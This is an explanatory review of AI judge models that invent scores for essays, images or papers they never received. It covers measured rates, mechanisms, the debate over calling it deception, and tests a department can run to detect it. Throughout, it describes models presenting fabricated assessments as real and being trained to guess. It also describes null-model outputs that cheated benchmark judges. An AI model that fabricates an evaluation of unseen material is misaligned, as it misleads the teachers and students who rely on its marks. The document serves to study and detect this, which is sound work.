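The next table presents all the results so that higher is better, but the rows still measure different things. They therefore don't establish that models went from inventing a missing input about 90% of the time in 2024 to under 10% in 2026.

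| Test | What was missing | Task | What counted as a good reply | Good replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, Response Evaluation | Query, article or response | Rate a response | Meets every requirement | 7% to 29% |
| Anthropic, missing references | Attachment, template text or earlier conversation | Various requests | Doesn't invent the missing piece | 82% to 94% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 system card | Chart | Answer a question about it | No confident answer | 13.3% for o3, 91% for GPT-5 |
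| Asadi and colleagues, Phantom-0 | Image | Answer a question about it | Doesn't describe the image as if it were there | Below 40% on average |

A high rate for missing images shows that a model can behave as if it had received something it hadn't, but the percentage doesn't apply to essays. Models may process images and text differently, and a missing image also differs from an empty pair of quotation marks, which at least appears in the prompt.

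The task also matters. A question about one chart requires one answer, while a rubric requires several scores and often a comment, and mostly describes what a good or bad essay looks like. The rubric therefore gives the model more material for inventing an essay, but also more chances to detect that the essay is missing. None of these tests shows which effect is stronger.

The scoring rules differ as well. Suppose the judge model replies to request 417: "I don't see an essay here, but assuming it argues for charging drivers, I would give it 7, 6, 8 and 7." Asadi and colleagues would not count the equivalent reply about an image as a mirage, because it admits the assumption. OpenAI might not count it as a confident answer. Hao and colleagues would fail it, because they want the model to refrain from rating. It could pass or fail under Anthropic's rule, because the model mentions that the essay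 is missing but doesn't ask for it. The department's program would still record a score of 28 out of 40.

For a marking program, then, the strictest rule is the right one. A reply fails if it contains marks, whatever else it says.

Finally, researchers who want a difficult test look for prompts that make models fail, while texts go missing in real marking because something goes wrong with the files. None of the four tests combines a current model, a missing text and a marking rubric, so none gives the rate for essay 417.

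### From a rate to a number of false marks

A department still has to decide how much to worry. If it marks N essays, loses a share f of them and uses a model with invention rate h, the expected number of invented marks is

invented marks = N × f × h

For 1,000 essays, the results might look like this. The rates are only examples, taken from the range above:

| Essays lost | h = 6% | h = 18% | h = 90% |
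|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 1,000, because of a fault in the template | 60 | 180 | 900 |

A low invention rate makes a large failure easy to notice, but a small one can still go unnoticed. Suppose the model invents marks for 18% of missing essays. If the template loses all 1,000 essays, about 820 replies will report a missing essay, and somebody will surely notice. But if it loses one, there is an 18% chance that the model will invent a mark and nobody will find out.

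The formula assumes that the program asks only once. Many programs repeat a request when the reply isn't in the expected form, and "There is no essay here" isn't four numbers. If each attempt has the same chance h of producing invented marks, the chance of getting them within k attempts is

1 − (1 − h)^k

If a model invents a score for a missing document 18% of the time, a program that retries up to five times until it gets a score has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.82⁵) of ending up with an invented one. It would discard any replies that correctly said the document was missing. The program should instead accept "missing" as a valid answer and stop retrying.

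Both calculations also assume that h is the same for every prompt. An average of 18% over 500 different prompts could mean that the model fails 18% of the time on each prompt, or that it always fails on 90 of them and never on the other 410. The department sends almost the same template every time, so its own rate could be close to 0% or close to 100%, and the department can't work out which from a published average.

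The department can measure the rate by sending the template with no essay 300 times. If it gets no marks, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would produce at least one set of marks in about 95% of such 300-request trials. At 150 tokens each, the 300 requests contain about as much text as 21 ordinary requests with essays. The department would need separate trials for an unfilled placeholder, a login page and an essay that stops after the first page, since a model may invent marks in one of these cases and not another. It would also have to repeat the trials whenever it changed the template or the model.

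## Why does a model invent the document instead of reporting that it is missing?

Suppose the department tests its template by sending it 300 times without an essay, and the model returns marks 40 times. The department could reword the template, change the reply format or switch to another model. The best choice depends on why the model produced the marks. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right.

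### A prompt that implies an essay

Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, teaches it to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In ordinary writing, a request to mark "the essay below" is usually followed by an essay and then marks. It is much rarer for the essay to be missing and the reply to point this out, so four scores and a comment are a likely continuation of request 417.

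If this explanation is right, models should invent documents more often when the prompt implies more strongly that there is one. Asadi and colleagues found this with images. Adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" when nothing was attached sharply increased the mirage rate. Without that line, chat products noticed the missing image more often than the same companies' models did when accessed through an API, perhaps because the products have extra safeguards. With the line, the chat products did about as badly as the models accessed through an API.

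The evaluation instruction that pushed most models above 90% was to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data". This wording implies that the evidence exists, though one might expect the instruction to make a model look for it. "Base your marks only on the essay" could have the same effect in a marking template.

The diagnoses that models invent also fit this explanation. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any image, and it named a disease far more often than it reported a normal result. In written text, the reply to a request for a "final diagnosis" is usually a disease, even though most moles are harmless.

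This explanation can't be complete, because the same models often do report a missing input. Developers train them further after pretraining, partly to make them do so. Something else must determine whether a model reports the missing document or invents one on a given prompt.

### A signal that is often too weak

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for that decision inside ten open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Half of their text questions were unanswerable, because they had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or needed several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

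Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared the best-scoring token that would begin an answer with the best-scoring token that would begin a reply such as "I don't know":

margin = (highest score for answering) − (highest score for abstaining)

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases.

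The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that an answer was unavailable. But on average, the margin was still too high, at zero or above, for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The researchers then identified the components of each model that affected the margin most, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. Strengthening the components that favoured abstaining by a factor of up to three reduced false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a factor of 1,000 didn't eliminate false answers.

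This is the best causal evidence for text, since the researchers changed the components and observed the effect. But the main experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are probably far smaller than the models a department would buy. The experiments also tested passages that lacked an answer, while request 417 had an empty space between two quotation marks, and one may be easier for a model to detect than the other.

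### What a guess earns

The weak signal could come from how developers train and test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question. If a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, the student should always guess.

Their argument begins with pretraining. To produce only true statements, a model would have to be able to distinguish true statements from plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test of this ability in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and prove that, roughly,

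rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test

The proof includes correction terms, which are small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Some facts, such as birthdays, have no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

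Nothing in the training text reveals what student 417 wrote either. That explains why an invented essay will be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the model invents one instead of declining. For this, Kalai and colleagues turn to scoring. Let p be the chance that a guess is right, and L the number of points a wrong answer costs. A right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, so

expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × L

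Suppose a correct answer scores one point, an abstention scores zero, and a guess has probability p of being right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the guess has an expected score of p, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing beats abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

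OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which succeeds one time in 365. Suppose a test of essay marking counts a model's mark as correct if it is within one point of the teacher's, and teachers give 30% of essays a mark between 27 and 29. A model that always returns 28 is right 30% of the time.

| Guess | Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
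|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's birthday | 0.3% | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| One of four options | 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| A mark of 28 for an unseen essay | 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| Abstaining | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described the work in the paper he co-wrote as "entirely theoretical". The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes experiments. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked two OpenAI models each of 4,326 factual questions twice, once without a scoring rule and once with a statement that only correct answers would get credit. The last column subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which gives the score when each wrong answer loses one point.

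| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct − wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

Without a rule, o4-mini would rank first by accuracy even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The result for GPT-5-mini is more useful to someone writing a marking prompt, because adding one statement almost eliminated its abstentions.

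Stating a penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but only partly. With a stated penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With a stated penalty of three or nine points, all four of the larger models tested scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten popular tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. In WildBench, judge models rate replies from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some invented content can get 5 or 6. A reply saying that the essay is missing could therefore score lower than one that invents marks for it.

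This argument doesn't fully explain request 417. The tests contain complete questions, so nobody directly rewards a model for grading a missing essay. The habit of guessing would have to carry over from hard questions to missing documents. Anthropic's explanation of Claude Mythos 5's results, that the model tends to attempt an answer, suggests that this can happen. In the essay Hetzscholdt published, Claude also suggests that developers tolerate invention because users complain about refusals and don't notice an invented analysis. That is plausible, but the essay includes no measurement of the effect.

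If training causes the problem, different training should reduce it, as the large drop from o3 to GPT-5 on missing charts suggests. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method meant to stop models that accept images from producing mirages. Needless refusals remained a problem, and how often they occurred varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

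### A form with no place for "not received"

A department can't retrain the judge model, but it can change the reply format. Under the template for essay 417, the model replies with four scores and a sentence. A stricter program might require the reply in JSON, which stores data in named fields, and reject any reply with a score that isn't a number from 0 to 10. A model that follows the format then has no correct way to report a missing essay.

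*PhantomFill* (2026) tested models on questions for which there was no evidence, changing only the format of the reply: ordinary prose, a form in which every field accepted "insufficient_evidence", or a form with required fields and no such option. When the form required a sentiment, such as positive or negative, a model invented one in all 40 trials. When every field accepted "insufficient_evidence", GPT-5.5 used it every time and Claude Opus almost every time.

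The type of field mattered too. GPT-5.5 filled in a required sentiment in 20 of 20 trials but invented a customer quotation in 0 of 20, writing a disclaimer in that field instead. A score from 0 to 10 is like the sentiment field, because the model must choose from a fixed set of values. A judge model might therefore fill in all four scores and report the missing essay only in the comment.

It is safer to allow the missing value in every field, as *PhantomFill* did:

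```
"argument":     0 to 10, or "not_received"
"evidence":     0 to 10, or "not_received"
"organisation": 0 to 10, or "not_received"
"language":     0 to 10, or "not_received"
"comment":      text, or "not_received"
```

Adding a field for the essay's status might not be enough if the four scores were still required, because the model could report that the essay was missing and still have to score it.

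The department could also tell the model to check for an essay before marking. Instructions like this can work well in prose. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini invented no answers in a 50-question test when told to abstain if evidence was lacking. The test was small, and both models are old. They also abstained needlessly on 10% of the questions they could have answered. At that rate, the department would get about 100 false reports of missing essays for every 1,000 essays. It could quickly dismiss them by checking the saved prompts, but a teacher using a chat window would have to investigate each one.

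Telling a model not to invent content may not work if the output form has required fields. *PhantomFill* tested this combination, and the instruction made no difference for four of the six models. A prompt that works in a chat window may therefore fail inside a program that requires those fields.

Researchers' tests often use answer formats like this. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a study of missing and unrelated images, uses a basic prompt that tells the model to "respond with the option letter only" when a question has options. The answer format may therefore contribute as much as the model does to some of the high rates in such studies. This hardly matters for a marking program, because its answer format is usually just as strict.

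This explanation has the most direct practical support. *PhantomFill* didn't test essay marking, but a department could repeat the comparison in an afternoon by sending 600 requests with no essay attached, 300 in the old format and 300 in the new one.

### Assuming an image and guessing without one

A mark for a missing essay might be a guess that the model presents as a judgement. Asadi and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without their images, using two different prompts. In mirage mode, they sent the usual prompt, which assumed that the image was there. In guess mode, they added that the image was missing and told the model, "Take your best guess based on your knowledge."

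If the model were doing the same thing in both modes, its accuracy should have been about the same. It was lower in guess mode on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 university-level questions, the model was more accurate in mirage mode in 23 subject categories, less accurate in 5 and equally accurate in 2. If the modes were equal, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 5 would occur less than once in 1,000 trials, assuming the subjects are independent.

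Asadi and colleagues infer that a model without an image can operate in at least two modes. In guess mode, it seems to reason cautiously from what the question openly reveals. In mirage mode, it behaves as though there were an image and can draw on hidden patterns in the questions.

The prompt changed the answers, but the result doesn't establish what the model did internally. The guess prompt also asked for a written reason, which could itself have affected the answers. And if the model had seen some of the questions during training, the usual prompt might have resembled them more closely. Mentioning a test's name raised accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that familiarity matters. The comparison covers only one model, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

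Telling a judge model that the essay is missing and asking it to guess a mark may not reproduce what happens when the essay is missing and the model isn't told. Anyone testing a marking template should therefore use the ordinary prompt with the essay left out.

### Probes inside two image models

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the much larger Qwen3-VL 32B. They wanted to know whether a model can ignore an image it has been given, so they studied replies to requests that included an image.

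They asked each question with and without its image. If the answers were the same and the wording was very similar, they labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like", because the image had apparently made little difference. They counted wording as very similar if the cosine similarity was above 0.7, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. If the model admitted it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the reply given with the image "non-mirage-like". They set aside the unclear cases.

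They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model works. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one label if the total is high and the other if it is low. If this rule works on new examples, the activations contain information about the label.

A probe might succeed just by detecting the topic. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question four times, and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage-like reply and another did not. They also trained a classifier that used only the words of the reply. The table gives the accuracy of methods trained on these matched pairs. Random guessing would score 50%.

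| Model and method | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | MedXpertQA (medical exams) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, linear probe | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Ovis, words only | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Ovis, difference probe | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen, linear probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen, words only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% | 52.2% |
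| Qwen, difference probe | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% | 77.4% |

The ordinary linear probes beat the words-only classifier every time, though by barely more than a point for Ovis on MedXpertQA. The difference probe, which used the change in activations between the request with the image and the request without it, did much better. But the labels came from comparing the replies to those same two requests, and nearly identical replies should produce similar activations, so some of the probe's success probably comes from how the examples were labelled.

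Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two mechanisms. With "textual biases", the model answers from patterns in the question and ignores visual information. With "spurious images", it forms a false internal image and answers from that. For essay 417, the equivalents would be returning 28 because that is a common mark, or internally representing a particular essay and marking it.

Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question text gives little help. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that drew mirage-like replies needed an image, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. But the figure was 99% for VQA-RAD questions that drew non-mirage-like replies, so the high rate seems to reflect the whole question set rather than the mirages. Training probes only on questions that needed an image also didn't improve the probes.

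Nobody has tested the split causally by changing the activations thought to represent a false image and seeing whether the answer changes. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* also notes that they never tried giving a model the wrong image. The work covers only images, so it can't show whether a judge model forms a similar false representation of an essay.

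### Deception, indifference or error

People who agree about the behaviour still disagree about what to call it. In his essay, Hetzscholdt calls the share of confident answers about missing charts a "deception rate". Deception ordinarily means trying to make someone believe what one takes to be false. The teacher on OpenAI's forum almost believed in an answer that she couldn't find, but that doesn't show whether the model was trying to deceive her.

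The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed a different word for the output of language models, "bullshit", in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2024. According to Hetzscholdt's essay, they use it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech that is indifferent to the truth. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hetzscholdt says the word fits missing documents unusually well, since a model holds no belief about a file it never received and so can't be lying about it.

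Two replies from 2025 reject the label, one as misleading and the other as a category mistake (applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing). If a model can't care about truth, calling it indifferent to it may be just as odd, and the same objection would presumably apply to "deception".

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as classification errors, like mistaking a cat for a dog in a photograph. This explanation needs no assumptions about a model's beliefs or aims, and it suggests changing how answers are scored as a remedy. But "error" may suggest that the model lacks the information to do better. Nguyen and colleagues instead describe a failure of control, because their models carried signs that a question was unanswerable and answered it anyway. The results in *PhantomFill* fit that description, since the models it tested reported the lack of evidence when the form allowed it.

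These findings also weaken the claim that a model has no internal signal that something is missing. They don't establish deception, because a model can have a signal that an answer is unavailable without aiming to hide that fact. Stronger evidence of deception would be written reasoning in which the model notes that the essay is missing and plans to conceal this, followed by marks as if for a real essay. If the provider shows the model's reasoning, the department could look for such cases in its blank runs.

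## Can the score alone show that nothing was read?

A teacher who sees only the score of 28 out of 40 for essay 417 has almost no way to tell that the model received no essay. Judge models give most real essays middling marks, and they tend to do the same when they guess without an essay. The teacher can learn much more from a large batch of scores, especially if the department can compare it with scores from a blank run.

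### Marks that crowd towards the middle

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's marks with human marks for 50 first-year bioscience essays. The researchers chose essays of about 1,500 words with a wide range of human marks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked every essay on seven criteria, each from 0 to 100, under four prompting conditions.

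The averages were fairly close. The human markers' overall average was 66.1, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 points below that to 7.3 above it. The spread was very different. On the individual criteria, the models' marks had only 28% to 76% of the standard deviation of the human marks. (The standard deviation measures how far marks typically lie from their average.)

ChatGPT gave weak essays higher marks than human markers did, and strong essays lower ones. According to the paper's statistical model, an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from ChatGPT, and an essay with a human mark of 80 would get about 67. A judge that gave every essay 67 without reading any would produce nearly the same marks.

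It would be a mistake to conclude that ChatGPT hadn't read the essays. Kay and colleagues also had each model mark 15 of them five times, in a new chat each time, and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

ICC = variance between essays / (variance between essays + variance between repeat runs)

If the essays had been missing from otherwise identical prompts, the marks would have varied only by chance between runs, and the ICC would have been close to 0. For the overall mark, it was 0.97 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with GPT-5.1 Instant. The marks therefore depended on something in the essays, possibly length or topic rather than quality, although they hardly followed the human marks. The human marks are an imperfect standard, because only one person marked each essay and markers often disagree.

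Judges' scores cluster near the middle of the scale, so a score there looks normal. To explain why an invented score looks normal, we also need to know where judges' scores fall when they have little or nothing to read.

### Two blanks, and the answer "Yes"

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judge models two identical answers and asked which was better. The only sensible reply is a tie. The title refers to the small current that light sensors produce even in the dark.

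When both answers were the same real text, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie in all 40 trials. When both were empty or both contained only spaces, it preferred one of them in all 40 trials of each kind. An average over the three groups would suggest that the model prefers one of two identical answers two thirds of the time, which is wrong for both real text and blanks.

The 40 trials with empty answers amount to little more than one observation, because they all used the same prompt, with the settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible. A habit of choosing by position may explain the result. When the two answers were equally good but worded differently, Llama chose the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs.

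Newer judges did well when comparing two identical real texts. In one test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrongly preferred one of the two in 2 of 102 cases with a neutral prompt and in none with a stricter one. In a larger test, a Qwen3.5 model did so in none of 485 cases with either prompt. But Usami and colleagues didn't give these judges any blanks, so the results don't show whether the fault with blanks remains.

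Some older judges also accepted worthless answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) asked models to mark answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect against a list of right answers. In some tests the answer was always "Yes" or always "Sure". Several judges, notably Llama-2 70B, marked many of these as correct, though the judges more often rejected answers that just repeated the question.

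Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge given an irrelevant answer may evaluate one of the listed correct answers instead, though they didn't test this. If they're right, and a department's marking prompt includes a model answer but the student's essay is missing, the judge could mark the model answer and return a very high score.

They also estimated how lenient each judge was when it didn't know the right verdict. In their model, a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub> and otherwise says "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>, so

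chance of accepting a wrong answer = (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>

This comes to about 34% for Llama-2 70B (0.34 × 0.99) and about 9% for GPT-4 Turbo (0.13 × 0.69). All these judges date from 2024 or earlier.

The most extreme result comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), which tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. One had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares replies, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. This shows that a judge model can give a high score to a reply that has nothing to do with the task. The researchers were trying to cheat the tests, however, so the result doesn't predict the score for an empty essay.

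### A research paper reduced to its title

In the study most like a blank run for texts, Ye, Pang and colleagues (*Are We There Yet?*, 2024) gave an empty paper to three GPT-4o-based systems that review research papers. Two detected that the paper was empty. The third, LLM Review, praised its "novel methodology" and called it well written.

The researchers then put back some of the text. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 10.

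| What the system received | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 ± 0.98 | 2.96 ± 0.28 | 4.83 ± 0.60 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 ± 0.58 | 3.36 ± 0.80 | 5.76 ± 0.42 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 ± 0.60 | 3.41 ± 0.91 | 5.82 ± 0.38 |

Even the two systems that had caught the empty paper rated papers when given only their titles. Providing only the title lowered the average score by about half a point to one point, and on average a title-only paper scored as well as or better than 42% of full papers.

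Ye and colleagues say that the differences between ratings for a title and for a whole paper aren't statistically significant because the confidence intervals overlap, but this is doubtful because the ± figures look more like standard deviations. Standard deviations describe the spread of individual ratings. Two sets of ratings can overlap a great deal even when their averages clearly differ. If so, the table supports only the narrower conclusion that a single rating is a poor guide to how much of the paper the model received.

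The ratings were even less helpful when part of the paper was there. Removing everything after the introduction changed the average rating by only 0.05 to 0.23 points. Essay 418, which lost its second half, could therefore get an ordinary mark based on the half the judge did read.

*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) describes a similar result for one paper. The model gave essentially the same answers whether it had the abstract or the full text. When it had only the title, it used the abstract of another paper in the same batch, so a score produced that way would be based on the wrong paper's text.

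Length alone may explain part of the difference in scores between a title and a full paper. *MMReview* (2025) found that models tended to give longer papers higher scores, which human reviewers' scores didn't justify. Ye and colleagues found the same tendency.

### How to do a blank run

For a blank run, the department can reuse the 300 requests without an essay that it sent to measure the invention rate, this time examining the scores. The best result is that every reply reports the missing essay, leaving no invented scores to study.

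If the usual request includes the essay's title or the student's name, the department needs two runs without the essay text, one with those details and one without. Otherwise it might miss a judge that notices when a request is completely empty but still gives a mark when it receives only a title.

Each request should also start a new session. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) scored each finance or accounting paper four times in fresh sessions, so that the model wouldn't rank it against papers it had just seen. Kay and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. With only the rubric, the models gave higher marks, in a narrower range, when they marked all 50 essays in one chat than when each essay had its own chat. So a blank run in fresh sessions would be a poor comparison for real marks from one long chat.

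### What one score of 7 reveals

Suppose a judge scores essays from 0 to 10. Suppose also that its blank-run scores have a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while its scores for real essays have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Both sets roughly follow a bell curve, and the department knows from past audits that 2% of the scores in its spreadsheet belong to missing essays.

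An essay gets a 7. The height of each bell curve at 7 gives the likelihood of that score, and the ratio of the two heights is

likelihood ratio = (1 / 0.5) / [(1 / 1.5) × e^(−(7 − 6.5)² / (2 × 1.5²))] ≈ 3.2

A score of 7 is therefore about 3.2 times as likely if the essay was missing. But missing essays are rare, so the department has to multiply this ratio by the odds it started with:

odds that the essay was missing = (0.02 / 0.98) × 3.2 ≈ 0.065

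A score of 7 triples the probability that the essay never arrived, but only to about 6%, so about 94 of every 100 essays with a 7 did arrive.

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the essay was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | Below 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 3.2 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.3% |
| 9 | 0.004 | Below 0.01% |

The ratio peaks at about 3.2, for a score just above 7, so no single score can raise the probability much beyond 6%.

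A score of 5 seems to make it very unlikely that the essay was blank, but that result depends on the bell curve being accurate far from its centre. If the judge occasionally gave a blank a 5, perhaps once in 200 runs, the probability that the essay was blank would be much higher than in the table, though still below 2%.

A judge that gives an essay's argument a high score usually gives its organisation a high score too, so the second, third and fourth criterion scores add much less evidence than the first. If all four scores were 7s and were independent, the likelihood ratio would be 3.2⁴, or about 100, and the probability would rise to 67%. Because the scores are related, the actual increase is smaller.

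Scoring the same essay again doesn't help much either. A missing essay would probably get another score near 7, but so would a real essay that deserves a 7.

The made-up figures also assume that blank-run scores are higher than real ones and closer together. In Ye and colleagues' tests, all three systems gave lower ratings when they had a title than when they had the whole paper, and only AI Scientist's title-based ratings were closer together. A department has to measure its own judge before it can use this calculation.

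### What a batch reveals

Now suppose that a fault in the template has removed every essay. With the same figures, each score multiplies the odds that the whole batch is missing by about 2 on average, though some scores raise the odds by more and others lower them. The odds typically grow about 1,200-fold after 10 scores and about 1.5 million-fold after 20. Even if the department had thought such a fault very unlikely, 20 scores should change its mind.

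The department could reach the same conclusion from the spread alone. For 20 real essays, a standard deviation of 0.5 or less would occur by chance less than once in a million batches.

A narrow spread can also have other causes. The department's students may all have written similar essays, or the judge may give marks that are closer together than usual, as ChatGPT did in Kay and colleagues' single-chat condition. A narrow spread is a good reason to look at the saved prompts, but it doesn't prove that the essays are missing.

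Missing essays are much harder to detect from a batch's scores when there are only a few of them. If 20 of 1,000 essays disappear, the average score rises from 6.50 to 6.51 and the standard deviation falls from 1.50 to 1.49. Both changes are well within the ordinary variation between classes. Even if the department knew exactly what standard deviation to expect, about 110 of the 1,000 essays would have to be missing before the measured value fell two standard errors below it, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

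### How to do a swapped run

A judge that rewards only length could pass a blank-run test, so the replacement essay in a swapped run should be about as long as the original. When Usami and colleagues tested whether judges could pick the better of two answers, they similarly used only pairs that differed in length by at most 20 words.

The department could choose ten pairs of essays to which the judge gave very different scores, such as a 4 and a 9, and send each essay again in a new session under the other essay's number, title and student name. If the scores depend mainly on the text, the essay that scored higher before should do so again. If they depend mainly on the title or name, the other essay should now score higher.

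If neither matters, each text in a pair is equally likely to score higher, so the originally higher-scoring text would win all ten pairs with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Ten wins would therefore be good evidence that the judge's scores depend on the text, though not that it judges the text well.

Another version of the test gives the judge an essay on the wrong subject, such as a chemistry report under the question about charging drivers. The judge should report the mismatch or give very low marks for argument and evidence, though the mark for language could reasonably stay high. If it still gives the report 7 for its case on road charging, it is probably basing that mark on the question rather than the report.

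Both tests can show that the judge's scores usually depend on the text, but not that the judge had received essay 417 when it gave the essay a 28.

### Medical questions without the pictures

Researchers have used the blank run much more widely for images. Asadi and colleagues asked four leading models the questions from six well-known tests, first with the images or videos and then without them. They define the mirage score as

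mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the top. For every model and test, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added.

Part of this is luck. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 70% with the scans, random guessing would have a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%. A high mirage score therefore shows that a model can earn much of its score without the images, but not that it ignores them when it has them.

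The same calculation works for marking. In the earlier example, a judge that always returned 28 came within one point of the teacher's mark for 30% of essays. If a judge with access to the essays did so for 40%, its mirage score would be 75%. The difference of 10 percentage points better measures what reading the essays contributed. Asadi and colleagues also recommend reporting the difference between results with and without images.

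They then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the questions. A judge model trained on a department's past marks could likewise learn which marks the department's teachers usually give, and agree with them quite often without reading much.

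### Removing the questions that need no picture

In B-Clean, the remedy from Asadi and colleagues, each model first answers every question without the image. Every question that at least one model got right is then removed, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images. The table gives their accuracy before and after this cleaning.

| Test | Questions before → after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
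|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions on each test. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three tests, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. After cleaning, those two were only one or two percentage points apart on about 500 questions, so their new order could be chance.

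Lucky guesses also explain many of the removals. MMMU-Pro questions have four options. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, of the questions, and B-Clean would remove those questions. With five options, as on the other two tests, the figure would be 49%. The actual removals were 74% to 77%, so the models did find clues in the text, but the removals don't show that three quarters of the questions can be answered without looking.

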